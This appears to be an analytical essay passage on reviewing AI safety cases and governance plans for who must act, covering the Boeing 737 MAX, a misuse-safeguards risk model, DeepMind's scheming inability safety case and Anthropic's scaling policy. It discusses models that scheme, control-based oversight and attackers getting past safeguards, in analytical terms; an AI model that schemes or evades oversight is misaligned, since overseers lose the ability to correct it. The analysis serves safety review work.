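
Other researchers have studied agents designed to predict their own actions. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) analyses Self-AIXI, a theoretical agent that is uncertain of its own strategy and predicts its later moves instead of searching through plans. The paper compares this to how people plan without knowing which strategy they will end up following. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026) considers agents whose predictions determine their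 behaviour, which then supplies the data for their next predictions. Such a loop may have no single policy that is stable against every alternative. Under standard assumptions, it does have policies that are stable against small changes, and a stable mixture of policies if the agent may randomise.

### Writing a plan with later steps

The securitist view is the most useful starting point for a practical plan, with probabilities for whatever the planner cannot settle yet. The work has five steps, and the hospital figures use today's standards.

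1. List every later step, its date and who will be in charge by then. A company's commitment to pause its AI development, for example, may fall to executives who never made it.
2. Settle now whatever a decision today can settle, for instance by signing a contract or paying in advance. If the hospital could sign a binding staffing contract today for a fee of k, tool A would be worth 6 − k. The contract would beat tool B if the fee was below 2.
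3. Give every remaining step a probability, based on how often the same people have carried out similar steps under similar pressure. An outsider may judge this better than the planner. Records from other people, or from before a change in how the organisation works, can mislead in the same way as the random players' games.
4. Recalculate the value of the plan. If it needs three later steps and each has an independent probability of 0.8, the chance that all three happen is only 0.8³, or about 51%.
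5. Name what would raise each probability, and work out what the increase is worth. If an earmarked budget raised r from 0.4 to 0.8, the hospital's best choice would change from B, worth 4, to A, worth 5.2, so the earmark would be worth up to 1.2. Raising r from 0.1 to 0.4 would be worth nothing, because the hospital should order B either way.

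## Reviewing a safety case for who must do what

The hospital's managers know which later steps their plan needs because they wrote it. A safety case reviewer has to find such steps in another organisation's document, along with steps that depend on customers, attackers and regulators. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes how they spread to aircraft, cars and healthcare and, since 2024, to the most capable AI models.

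### The parts of a safety case

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, use a common notation called Claims Arguments Evidence. Here are its main parts, together with assumptions and the stated setting, for the hospital's tool A (the numbers are invented):

| Part | What it is | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claim | A statement about the world that the case has to support | Uncaught mistakes by tool A will affect at most 1 in 10,000 patients |
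| Argument | A step that breaks a claim into narrower ones, or replaces it with one that is easier to test | A mistake goes uncaught only if the tool makes it and no clinician checks |
| Evidence | Test results, records or expert judgement | In a trial, the tool made a serious mistake for 1 in 1,000 patients |
| Assumption | A premise that the argument relies on and does not establish | Clinicians check 95% of the output |
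| Stated setting | Where, by whom and for what people will use the system | Ranking patients on arrival at this hospital, with the extra staff in place |
| Defeater | A reason why a claim might be false despite the evidence | Clinicians may check less as they come to trust the tool |

If the tool makes a serious mistake for a fraction m of patients, and clinicians check a fraction p of its output, uncaught mistakes affect m(1 − p) of patients, assuming mistakes and lapses in checking are independent. With m at 1 in 1,000 and p at 0.95, the result is 1 in 20,000, half the limit. At the original checking rate of 0.6, it is 1 in 2,500, four times the limit. The trial of the tool is equally good evidence in both cases, so a reviewer who examined only the trial would miss the problem.

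The stated setting can also contain assumptions about what people will do. A ward described as having "the extra staff in place" fits that description only if managers keep paying for the staff. Other settings are so broad that the developer controls very little of what happens in them. For example, *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches a case for a model in widespread deployment, where many users can interact with it in open-ended ways.

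### Who must act for each premise

A reviewer can check these dependencies in four steps:

1. List every premise, including assumptions and any wording in the stated setting that implies conduct. Give each sentence a subject. "Outputs will be reviewed" becomes "the night-shift clinicians will review outputs".
2. Name who must act, or refrain from acting, for the premise to hold.
3. Work out what happens if they do not.
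4. Name who would notice, how soon, and what they could still do about it.

| Who must act | Example of a premise | What the reviewer should ask for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Developer, now | We tested the model with the tools that users will have | Records of the tests |
| Developer, later | We will withdraw the model if the risk rises | Who will decide, and what they did in similar cases |
| Customer | The hospital will have clinicians check the output | A contract and regular audits |
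| Attacker | People who try to misuse the model will give up within weeks | Tests by people at least as capable and persistent |
| Regulator | A government agency will warn us of new threats | A legal duty or a signed agreement |
| Nature | The model's abilities will grow gradually with training | Measurements and a safety margin |

The developer can normally ensure only the first kind of premise. A premise about the developer's later conduct needs a probability, for the reasons given in the previous section, and the other four kinds belong to the environment. If a premise depends on more than one actor, the reviewer should split it. Premises about attackers are the easiest to leave out. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reports that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems.

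If clinicians checked less of tool A's output than its safety case assumes, the hospital could find out from an audit, but the tool's developer might never know.

Reviewers should identify who must do what before they read the developer's risk analysis. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett et al., 2026) recommends this order because people who begin with the developer's list tend to stay within it. It also suggests that reviewers work alone before comparing results. If two reviewers name different actors for the same premise, the premise is probably worded too vaguely.

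### Hazards and conditions of use

Safety engineers separate a system from its environment when they define a hazard. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) defines a hazard as a state of the system that will lead to a loss under some worst-case set of environmental conditions. A loss is anything the people affected find unacceptable, such as a death or damage to the environment. Whether a release of radioactive material from a nuclear plant kills anyone may depend on the wind and the distance to the nearest city. Engineers can't control the wind and may have no say over the city, but they can control whether the plant releases the material. The release is therefore the hazard, even when the wind blows out to sea.

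In a decision table, a hazardous state would be a row with a loss in at least one column. The engineer's job is to keep the system out of such rows, without relying on favorable conditions to prevent the loss.

Leveson and Thomas draw the system boundary around the parts that the system's designers have some control over. This criterion is looser than the definition of an option, because it can include operators whose actions the designers cannot choose. Leveson and Thomas address this in their handbook by telling analysts not to assume that operators will perform as expected.

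A supplier of components has a harder problem, because it may not know what product its component will go into. The company that builds the product, called the integrator, makes many of the decisions on which safety depends. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, point to three standards under which suppliers pass conditions of use to the integrator:

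| Standard | Field | Name for the conditions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| IEC 61508 | Electronic safety systems in general | Safety manual |
| ISO 26262 | Road vehicles | Assumptions of use |
| EN 50129 | Railways | Safety application conditions |

For example, the maker of a brake controller might claim that the controller is safe if the car has a second power supply. The maker can't choose the wiring of a car it has never seen, but it can state what wiring its claim requires. Like the "assume" operation on a Cartesian frame, this removes the column where the car has no second supply and leaves a conditional claim. The standards also require a particular company to make the condition true.

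### The Boeing 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX 8 flown by Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, another MAX 8, flown by Ethiopian Airlines, crashed near Ejere in Ethiopia, killing all 157 on board. In both crashes, a faulty sensor had triggered MCAS, software that automatically pushed the aircraft's nose down.

Boeing had added MCAS because the new model's larger engines tended to push the nose up in some conditions. MCAS moved the stabilizer, the horizontal surface at the tail, when the pilots were flying manually with the flaps retracted and either of two sensors showed too steep an angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the sensor still showed a steep angle, MCAS acted again five seconds later.

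Boeing had considered what would happen if MCAS activated when it should not. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, reviewed that analysis. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) lists four assumptions that Boeing made about pilots:

- They would readily recognise the problem and could counter it by moving the controls in the normal way, without a special procedure.
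- They would not need exceptional skill or strength.
- They would act immediately to reduce the extra force on the controls.
- They would follow the emergency procedures that they had memorised in training.

Boeing used these assumptions for all its models, and they were consistent with guidance from the American regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Based on them, Boeing rated the hazard "major", which is below "hazardous" and "catastrophic". These ratings determine the safety requirements for equipment, procedures and training. Boeing's assumption about what pilots would do therefore helped set the requirements for the parts that Boeing itself controlled.

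Boeing had also tested pilots in a simulator. The test moved the stabilizer as MCAS would, but did not simulate the faulty sensor that could cause the movement, so the pilots had only the movement to deal with. In a real aircraft, the same fault also set off warnings that airspeed and altitude readings differed between the two sides of the cockpit, and a "stick shaker" that vibrates the control column.

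The crews on three flights met all of these at once:

| Flight | What the crew did | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lion Air, the flight before the accident | Countered several nose-down movements, switched off the electric trim, switched it back on, then off again when the problem returned | Landed safely |
| Lion Air, the accident flight | Countered more than 20 nose-down movements over six minutes, but not the last few in full | Crashed |
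| Ethiopian Airlines | Apparently switched off the electric trim, but with the nose still trimmed down; it was apparently on again shortly before the crash | Crashed |

The two Lion Air flights used the same aircraft, with the same Boeing design choices and the same difference of about 20 degrees between its sensors. Only the pilots' responses explain why one flight landed safely and the other crashed. The NTSB found that the pilots' responses on all three flights differed from each other and from what Boeing had assumed. It concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several alerts at once could affect pilots.

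The investigators looked to aircraft design rather than expecting better pilots. They noted that experts generally want designs that limit the consequences of human error. Their seven recommendations asked the FAA to have manufacturers consider every alert that might accompany a failure, to develop methods for testing assumptions about pilots, and to set standards for systems that show a crew which action matters most. A joint FAA and industry study had already reported in 2002 that no method existed for estimating how likely human error was with a given design.

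Between the two crashes, the FAA ordered an expanded emergency procedure, which told pilots to switch off the electric trim and leave it off. The procedure gave crews useful information, but safety still depended on their response. By September 2019, Boeing had developed a software update with additional layers of protection. Boeing had always been able to change the software, and a reviewer who asked what would happen if the pilots did not respond would have had reason to suggest doing so.

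### An argument that a model lacks an ability

Developers of AI models often make an inability argument, that a model cannot cause some kind of harm even without safeguards. Such an argument can still depend on what people do, as it does in the template by Goemans and colleagues for the risk that a model helps people carry out cyberattacks.

They divide the risk into familiar kinds of attack and new ones. For the familiar kinds, the developer writes risk models, each of which combines a type of attacker, a method and a target. It then tests the model on tasks that stand in for the real work. The claim holds if the model cannot raise an attacker's performance to that of a more skilled one. For new kinds of attack, the developer can't write such tests in advance, so the template relies on monitoring after release. Several premises depend on particular actors:

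| Premise | Who must act | Weakness noted in the template |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The test tasks are a good guide to real ability | Developer, now | Evaluators may have commercial reasons to choose tasks that the model does badly |
| The tests bring out the model's full ability | Developer, now | Some outsiders may have better methods or data, and keep them secret |
| Someone will detect new kinds of attack | Developer, later, with help from governments and security firms | Harm may come faster than anyone notices |
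| The developer will revise the case, or take the model offline if necessary | Developer, later | The developer has strong incentives not to withdraw a model |

The last two rows support the claim that new kinds of attack pose no unacceptable risk. The evidence is a set of plans for monitoring and response, which describe what the developer intends to do and give little information about what the model can do. Feakins and colleagues make a related objection, that this part of the template goes from claim to evidence without an argument between them.

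The last row also depends on how the developer releases the model. If the developer publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), anyone can keep a copy, and the developer can no longer take the model offline.

Goemans and colleagues assume several premises without giving evidence. One is that familiar and new attacks together cover all attacks, which is true by definition, so nobody has to act for it to hold. Another is that they have identified every important reason why tests might understate a model's ability. This could easily be false, but the diagram shows both premises in the same way. Their template also treats each claim as either true or false, though they suggest assigning probabilities in future work.

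### An estimate that depends on attackers

If a model can help with serious harm, the developer has to argue that its safeguards keep the risk low. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents such an argument for a hypothetical developer. It covers misuse by inexperienced people acting alone, and its central claim is that the assistant adds no more than a set amount of expected harm.

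The estimate starts with how long attackers are prepared to work. Let a be the expected number of attempts a year, D the damage from each success, f(t) the share of attackers who will spend time t, and p(t) the probability that an attempt of that length succeeds. The added risk is:

U = a · D · ∫ [p_post(t) − p_none(t)] · f(t) dt

Here p_post applies when attackers have the assistant with its safeguards, and p_none when they have no assistant. (The paper's formula for the second case prints the curve for an assistant without safeguards, p_pre, which seems to be a slip.) Safeguards enter the model as lost time:

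p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

An attacker who makes r requests at rate Q and spends an extra time E(r) trying to get past the safeguards has the same chance of success as someone who spent only r/Q with an unprotected assistant. The safeguards reduce risk because some people give up before spending the extra time.

| Input | Who settles it | What the developer can do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number of attempts, a | Attackers | Perhaps deter some by reporting users to the police |
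| Time they will spend, f(t) | Attackers | Very little |
| Damage per success, D | Attackers, the public's defences and chance | Help to strengthen those defences |
| Success without an assistant, p_none | Attackers and what is already available to them | Very little |
| Success with an unprotected assistant, p_pre | The model's abilities and the attackers' skill | Train a different model |
| Rate of requests, Q | Mainly attackers | Limit use |
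| Time lost to safeguards, E(r) | Safeguards and attackers' skill together | Strengthen the safeguards |

None of these inputs depends only on the developer. Even E(r), which measures the safeguards, also depends on who is trying to get past them.

An invented example shows how much the attackers' inputs matter. Suppose attackers make 10 attempts a year. An attempt has a 2% chance of success if the attacker completes 4 weeks of work with the assistant, and no chance otherwise. Half the attackers will spend up to 5 weeks in total, and half up to 12.

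| Situation | Expected successes a year |
| --- | --- |
| No safeguards | 0.2 |
| Safeguards add 6 weeks | 0.1 |
| Safeguards add 6 weeks, and attempts double | 0.2 |
| Safeguards add 6 weeks, and all attackers will spend 12 weeks | 0.2 |
| Safeguards add 9 weeks | 0 |

In the third and fourth rows, the risk is again as high as it was without safeguards, although the developer has changed nothing. The last row shows what the developer can do about it.

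Clymer and colleagues employ a "red team", people paid to try to defeat the safeguards, and require its members to be more competent on average than the expected attackers, with at least equal resources. The estimate of E(r) can then err on the safe side even though the developer doesn't control the attackers. Clymer and colleagues also list six assumptions behind the risk model, including that the number of attempts each year is fixed and that attempts are independent. They write that some are false but that a developer can make all of them conservative by choosing values that overstate the risk. This approach is sound, but someone still has to justify each value, and the researchers warn that too much caution would burden companies with false alarms.

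The simulation of how fast risk could rise after a sudden and complete failure of the safeguards assumes that the failure does not change the number or timing of attempts. This assumption deserves more scrutiny, because more attackers might try if they learned that misuse had become easier. It treats other actors as "fixed", in the sense described earlier, when it may be safer to model them as responsive.

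In their example simulation, risk takes three months to pass the limit after such a failure. The developer promises to correct the problem within one month, by improving the safeguards or restricting access, which leaves a margin of two months. But the evidence for this promise is the developer's own policy. The evidence that the safeguards will stay in place is the same policy, plus the judgement that no outsider is likely to be both willing and able to remove them. The developer itself is best able to remove them, and might do so under commercial pressure. A reviewer should ask for stronger evidence than a stated intention, especially since Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) found in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that vague commitments in twelve companies' policies made the companies' later decisions hard to predict.

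### Oversight that a customer does not acquire

A safety case can be reasonable for the company that wrote it and still fail for a customer. In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case in which it argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro, when used inside the company, was not capable of causing severe harm through scheming. A model schemes when it covertly pursues goals that its developer did not intend.

Barrett and colleagues tested whether a customer could rely on that case. They invented a company, RobotCorp, whose robots work alongside people and whose chief executive wants an AI agent to write product code. They found three obstacles:

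- DeepMind had made its claim for internal use, where it could assume that oversight of a certain quality existed.
- The case addressed only severe harm, which reviewers took to mean losses above $1 billion. RobotCorp wanted to keep losses below $10 million.
- The case had defeaters that nobody had resolved.

The first obstacle is a mistake about who controls what. Barrett and colleagues argue that DeepMind's "inability" case was really a control case, one in which safety depends on measures around the model. They write, "A customer acquires the AI, not the oversight environment". DeepMind can arrange oversight in its own offices, but RobotCorp must build its own, pay for it and show that it is adequate.

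Even for internal use, the premise needed more detail. According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, the published case did not specify which teams would use the model, what oversight would apply, or whether "internal" included the rest of Google, which has about 185,000 employees. The reviewers also found little evidence for the premise that ordinary oversight prevents severe harm. They credited the case with being unusually explicit about its structure and possible defeaters. They could not tell whether DeepMind had used it to decide on deployment or meant it only as research.

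Barrett and colleagues propose that developers supply component safety cases with their models, as suppliers do in other industries. In each one, the developer would state the conditions under which the claim holds, what the customer must do, and how the model can fail. Each case would apply only to an identified version and configuration of the model. For RobotCorp, a condition might read: "This claim holds only if your own staff approve every change to product code." RobotCorp could then decide whether it could meet the condition before buying the model.

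An inability case that assumed no oversight would be more convenient for customers. Barrett and colleagues expect such cases to become unworkable for the most capable models as their abilities grow. They know of no published case showing that a model has the right goals and is therefore safe in every setting, so customers have to write their own control cases.

Doing so changed RobotCorp's plan. The team could not justify general use of the model, so it limited the proposal to a coding agent for product development and added controls to both the development process and the robots. It also replaced the decision to deploy with a decision to pay for more controls and evidence. The draft claim covered three months, and if the model changed, the agent needed a new check before it could add code again. Because RobotCorp is fictional, the example shows that the approach can produce a more careful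 plan, but not that the controls would work.

### When an assumption is acceptable

A developer could fairly reply that every safety case needs assumptions. Nobody can test a model with every future user, and an aircraft designer has to make assumptions about pilots. Reviewers would never approve anything if they rejected every case that contained a simplification. Barrett and colleagues use the philosopher Catherine Elgin's term "felicitous falsehoods" for simplifications that are not strictly true but are true enough for the decision.

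An assumption is acceptable if the developer states it, has evidence for it, has someone monitoring it, and has a response ready if it fails. The cases above fall short in different ways. DeepMind only partly stated its assumption about oversight. Boeing stated its assumptions about pilots and ran tests, but the tests left out the alerts that would accompany a real failure. Clymer and colleagues state that the number of attempts is fixed, and support this with expert judgement. A real developer would also need someone to track the number, perhaps from account bans and police reports, and a rule for what to do if it rose.

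A response also has to come in time:

time to notice + time to respond < time until harm

The misuse case meets this condition on paper, since a response would take one month and harm would take three. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that their approach would not suit threats that develop within days. On the Lion Air flight, harm was minutes away. Only the crew or the aircraft itself could have responded in time, so a plan to revise the manual after an accident could not have protected that flight.

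Some risk remains even when an assumption meets all of these conditions. Safety engineers assign this residual risk to a named owner, who decides whether to accept it or spend more on reducing it. The reviewers of DeepMind's case found that it listed several possible defeaters without estimating the risk they posed or explaining why it was acceptable. Listing weaknesses helps a reviewer, but the owner still has to decide whether to accept the risk.

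### Training and release decisions taken as given

A developer can also treat its own decisions as fixed. Feakins and colleagues argue that much of the work on AI safety cases considers only whether a finished model is safe to deploy. The developer trains a model, tests it for dangerous abilities, and argues that the tests found nothing unacceptable. In aviation, by contrast, an engine is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its design, and the tests before release are one step among many.

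Engineers first try to eliminate a hazard, then reduce the risk that remains, then decide whether to accept what is left. A safety case that begins with a finished model has usually skipped the first step. The developer could have changed the training data, trained the model differently, chosen another design or decided not to build it. These options are missing rows in the decision table, and testing the existing model more carefully will not add them.

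The critique applies less to someone who has no say over training. When a hospital chooses between finished tools, other companies have already trained them, so a case about deployment covers the decision the hospital has to make. Goemans and colleagues also state that their template is for deployment decisions, and they expect later cases to inform decisions about whether to start or continue training. The omission becomes an error when a developer uses such a case as its whole argument for safety, because the developer made the choices about training and will make similar ones for its next model.

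A safety case can also mistake the developer's future choices for facts about the environment. Reviewers of DeepMind's case objected that it stated no conditions under which it would lapse, even though it relied on weakness in some abilities that are commercially useful and that the developer would therefore be working to improve. Whether such abilities stay weak for some months depends partly on what the developer does. Instead of forecasting that they will, the developer could promise to repeat the tests before any training run likely to improve them.

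For tool A, the limit was 1 uncaught mistake in 10,000 patients, and the tool's mistake rate was 1 in 1,000, so the hospital had to check at least 90% of the output. If the developer could retrain the tool to make a serious mistake for only 1 patient in 5,000, checking 50% would be enough, and the hospital could keep its original checking rate of 60% without the extra staff. A developer that takes the mistake rate as given won't compare the cost of retraining with the cost of those staff, and neither will a reviewer who reads only its deployment case.

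## Reviewing a governance plan for who must do what

Developers who could train safer models, or fewer of them, often argue that restraint by one company achieves little while its rivals carry on. Addressing this argument requires more than a single safety case. It requires a governance plan, which sets out how companies, governments or both will keep a technology's risks acceptable. Such plans often use the word "we", which may mean a company, an industry, a country or humanity, and its meaning sometimes changes within a paragraph.

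A reviewer can check a plan in three steps:

1. Replace each "we" with the name of an actor that can make decisions.
2. Separate what that actor can do from what it hopes others will do.
3. State how its act would change what the others are likely to do.

The first two steps show where the plan overstates an actor's control. The third helps catch control the plan overlooks, since an author who admits that rivals make their own decisions may then treat those decisions as fixed.

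### Who is "we"?

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), chief executive of Claude developer Anthropic, wrote, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." "We" could mean Anthropic, which can choose to slow down, although every other developer can carry on. It could also mean the whole industry, but nobody is in a position to make that decision for the industry.

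Amodei goes on to do much of the reviewer's work, because he divides his plan by who has to act:

| Step | Who must act | What Anthropic can do alone | What depends on others |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Embedded evaluators, outsiders with the access of employees | Each developer | Admit them to its own offices | Whether other developers do the same |
| Common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress | Companies in democratic countries, with government support | Propose terms and lobby for them | Whether rivals agree and governments help |
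| Coordination with authoritarian governments | Governments | Argue for it in public | Whether any government tries, and whether it succeeds |

Anthropic has taken the first step. Its evaluators include METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026).

The action a plan calls for needs as much attention as who is meant to take it. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that nobody knows what "pacing" means or how to enforce it. It could mean a cap on the computing power that companies use for AI research, or a ban on training new models until the safeguards are ready. These would require different laws and affect different companies. Until an author picks one, even a government with full authority over the industry has no definite proposal to consider.

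### The pause that Anthropic promised

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks. The policy was originally conceived as a set of if-then commitments. If a model reached a certain level of dangerous ability, Anthropic would put matching safeguards in place, and it would stop training or deploying such models until it had. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described this as "a public commitment" not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

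Anthropic's policy always had an exception, and Williams and Freund trace how it grew in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary for the research organisation GovAI. The 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of the same thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have to invest significantly in making the case to the US government for regulation.

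A pause is an option for Anthropic, so the old promise did not overstate the company's control over its rivals. But it depended on what Anthropic's managers would later do under heavy commercial pressure, and Williams and Freund already thought they were unlikely to pause. It also rested on the assumption that one company could build sufficiently strong safeguards. When Anthropic (2026) announced the rewrite, it cited a RAND report on the theft of model weights. RAND had found that its highest security standard, meant to stop the most capable state attackers, was not currently possible and would probably need help from national security agencies.

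### What version 3 separated

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, divides safeguards into two columns. One lists Anthropic's own plans, which it expects to achieve whatever its rivals do. The other lists recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic wrote that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It reasoned that the overall risk depends on several developers. If one stopped while others went ahead with weak protections, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research.

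The newest version is Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July. It was still the current one on the policy page that Anthropic (2026) updated on 2 December. It keeps the two columns. Here are two of the four thresholds, in shortened form:

| Ability of the model | Anthropic's plan | Recommendation for the industry |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Significantly helps people with basic technical training to make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons | Keep or improve its existing protections, such as filters and controls on access | Make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
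| Automates or dramatically speeds up AI research | Log all critical development work and search the logs for threats, test the model's alignment, and publish reports with outside review | Make a strong argument that nobody, including teams backed by the most powerful states, will become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |

This split carries out the second step of the review better than most governance documents do, but the middle column still mixes options with results. Keeping logs is an option, because Anthropic can decide to do it. Anthropic also plans for its own testers to become better at finding ways round its safeguards than all the participants in its established bug-bounty programmes combined, which is a result because it depends partly on how good those participants are. Anthropic partly acknowledges this problem, since it expects to meet the industry standard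 for the first threshold but won't guarantee it because attackers adapt.

Anthropic may still go ahead when the risk from the whole industry is high, on the argument that its own models add little to that risk, which it calls a marginal risk analysis. It must then publish what it knows about competitors' abilities and safeguards, how the comparison affected its decision, and what it did to encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role in the decision, the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve it. The company has the power to do all of these things. They make its reasoning visible but set no upper limit on the risk.

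### The appendix on competitors

Anthropic put the commitments that depend on rivals in an appendix, which covers three scenarios:

| Scenario | What Anthropic must know about its rivals | What it commits to |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic leads | "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model" | Delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
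| Rivals have strong safety measures | Strong evidence that every relevant competitor can make such an argument | Match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay as needed until it can |
| One rival has a better safeguard | Strong evidence that it is significantly better, and that Anthropic could match it at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

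The first two rows apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the threshold for automated AI research. They don't cover the case Anthropic gave as its reason for the rewrite, in which several developers are close together and at least one has weak safeguards, so no commitment to delay applies there. Anthropic added in version 3.1 that it remains free to pause in any circumstances and would strongly consider doing so, but this does not commit it to pausing.

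If Anthropic lacks strong evidence that a rival has good safety measures, the effect is the same as if the rival were careless. Suppose Anthropic has four relevant competitors and, for each one, an independent 0.8 chance of getting that evidence. The chance of getting it for all four is 0.8⁴, or about 41%, and every additional competitor lowers it further. Williams and Freund say that Anthropic used to start with strong safeguards and lower them if rivals fell short, whereas it now starts with weaker ones and raises them if rivals do well or if it has a clear lead.

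Suppose every developer adopted only the second row of the table. Each would have to keep its strong safeguards if all the others had them too, but none would have to act if none had them. Both situations are stable, and the rule would not move the industry from the worse one to the better one. Some developer has to go first, so the unconditional plans matter more than their modest content suggests. Embedded evaluators would also help, because they could give each company evidence about the others.

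Events in November 2026 tested the first row. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that Anthropic told investors in a filing on 10 November that it had met its threshold for automated research. Under the policy, the threshold can be met when the company observes or expects AI progress at double the earlier rate, with automation plausibly responsible for much of the increase. Anthropic based its finding on what it expects from future models and did not think its newest released model had met the threshold. Five days before the filing, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) had judged it plausible that the models of mid-July had already met it, while agreeing that catastrophic risks from them were low.

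The first row also requires clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. Amodei had written in September that AI was starting to speed up its own development across the industry. Anthropic would therefore find it hard to claim it has such evidence, so the commitment to delay is probably not in force. A reader who knew only that the company had crossed its most serious threshold might reasonably have expected a pause.

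### The dispute over version 3

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, wanted these policies to make companies work hard on safeguards and to give lawmakers something to build on. He never saw them as a way to make careful companies stop while others carried on. The old version threatened to work against both aims. It seemed to demand protection against state-backed attackers within about two years, and he saw no way to achieve that without pausing, possibly for years. It also gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold. He thinks a rigid promise is valuable if its author predicted the future correctly, but can otherwise force a company to do the wrong thing.

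Williams and Freund disliked the update at first but later viewed it more favourably. They agree that the collective problem is real, and they prefer an honest statement of limits to a promise the company would not keep. They also value the new risk reports, which cover models Anthropic uses only internally. But they think that dropping the pause makes Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks, and they worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. They also point out that Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress, and that it could have promised more unilaterally, such as a minimum number of safety staff.

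One of their objections concerns the third step of the review. They argue that a pause would be a credible signal that Anthropic takes the risk seriously, and could push others to act. If so, an analysis of what happens if Anthropic stops and everyone else continues assumes that rivals' behavior is fixed, even though Anthropic's pause might change it.

An invented example shows how much depends on this. Suppose that the world gets a value of 4 if every developer continues, 2 if Anthropic pauses alone, and 8 if Anthropic pauses and the others follow. Let k be the probability that they follow. A pause is then worth:

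8k + 2(1 − k) = 2 + 6k

This beats 4 if k is above one third. An author who treats rivals as fixed sets k to 0 and recommends continuing, while one who writes "we should all pause" has in effect set k to 1. The two might give opposite advice even if they agree on every value in the example.

Karnofsky did consider this influence, and his answer is the best reply to the objection. He thinks k is low now because of a "grey zone" in which a company can show neither that a model is safe nor that it is dangerous. A company that stopped in that zone would probably seem to be raising a false alarm. Anthropic gives the example of biological weapons, where its models pass most of the quick tests. It therefore can't make a strong argument that the risk is low, but those tests don't establish that the risk is high, and a longer laboratory trial was also ambiguous. Karnofsky accepts that stopping alone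 to raise the alarm might one day be the best choice, but he objects to promising it in advance.

That reply makes the disagreement an empirical one about k, and there is little evidence. Within months of the first policy, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks, and Anthropic believes that its example contributed. Amodei (2026) describes another channel in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and he finds that those companies then take much more interest in those practices. These examples suggest that a leader can influence its rivals when copying it requires little sacrifice, but they leave open whether rivals would copy a pause that required a large one.

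Influence can also do harm. Amodei says that a leading company does more to raise others' standards, but concedes that being ahead also accelerates the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, concludes that Anthropic induces its rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety, and thinks the harm outweighs the benefit. In the example, spurring rivals on makes continuing worth less than 4. If it lowered the value to 3, pausing would be better whenever k was above one sixth.

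The value of k also depends on how the company pauses. It can publish its evidence, let outsiders check that it has stopped, and offer to extend the pause if named rivals join by a certain date. Williams and Freund compare three possibilities: keeping the promise and pausing, keeping it and using the exception, or dropping it. A pause with an offer attached would add another row to their table. The second row of Anthropic's appendix is similar, except that Anthropic waits for its rivals to move first.

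### A short delay as a test

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced some small delays. Anthropic will experiment with waiting 14 days before using a new leading model for research on improving later ones. There is also a delay of about six weeks, which Anthropic may extend in January. CyberScoop reports that this longer delay applies to releasing a model, but Parekh (2026), in *AI*, describes it as a delay in starting to train the next one. A reviewer would want to know which account is correct, because a company can withhold a finished model from the public and still use it to build the next.

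Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14 days absurdly short. He supposes that, once AI starts rapidly improving itself, six more generations of Claude would bring it to the level he fears. Six 14-day waits would add up to 84 days. Parekh cites a Reuters report that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, which would add up to 12 to 18 months over six generations. These totals are upper limits on the time gained, because older models can continue the research during each wait.

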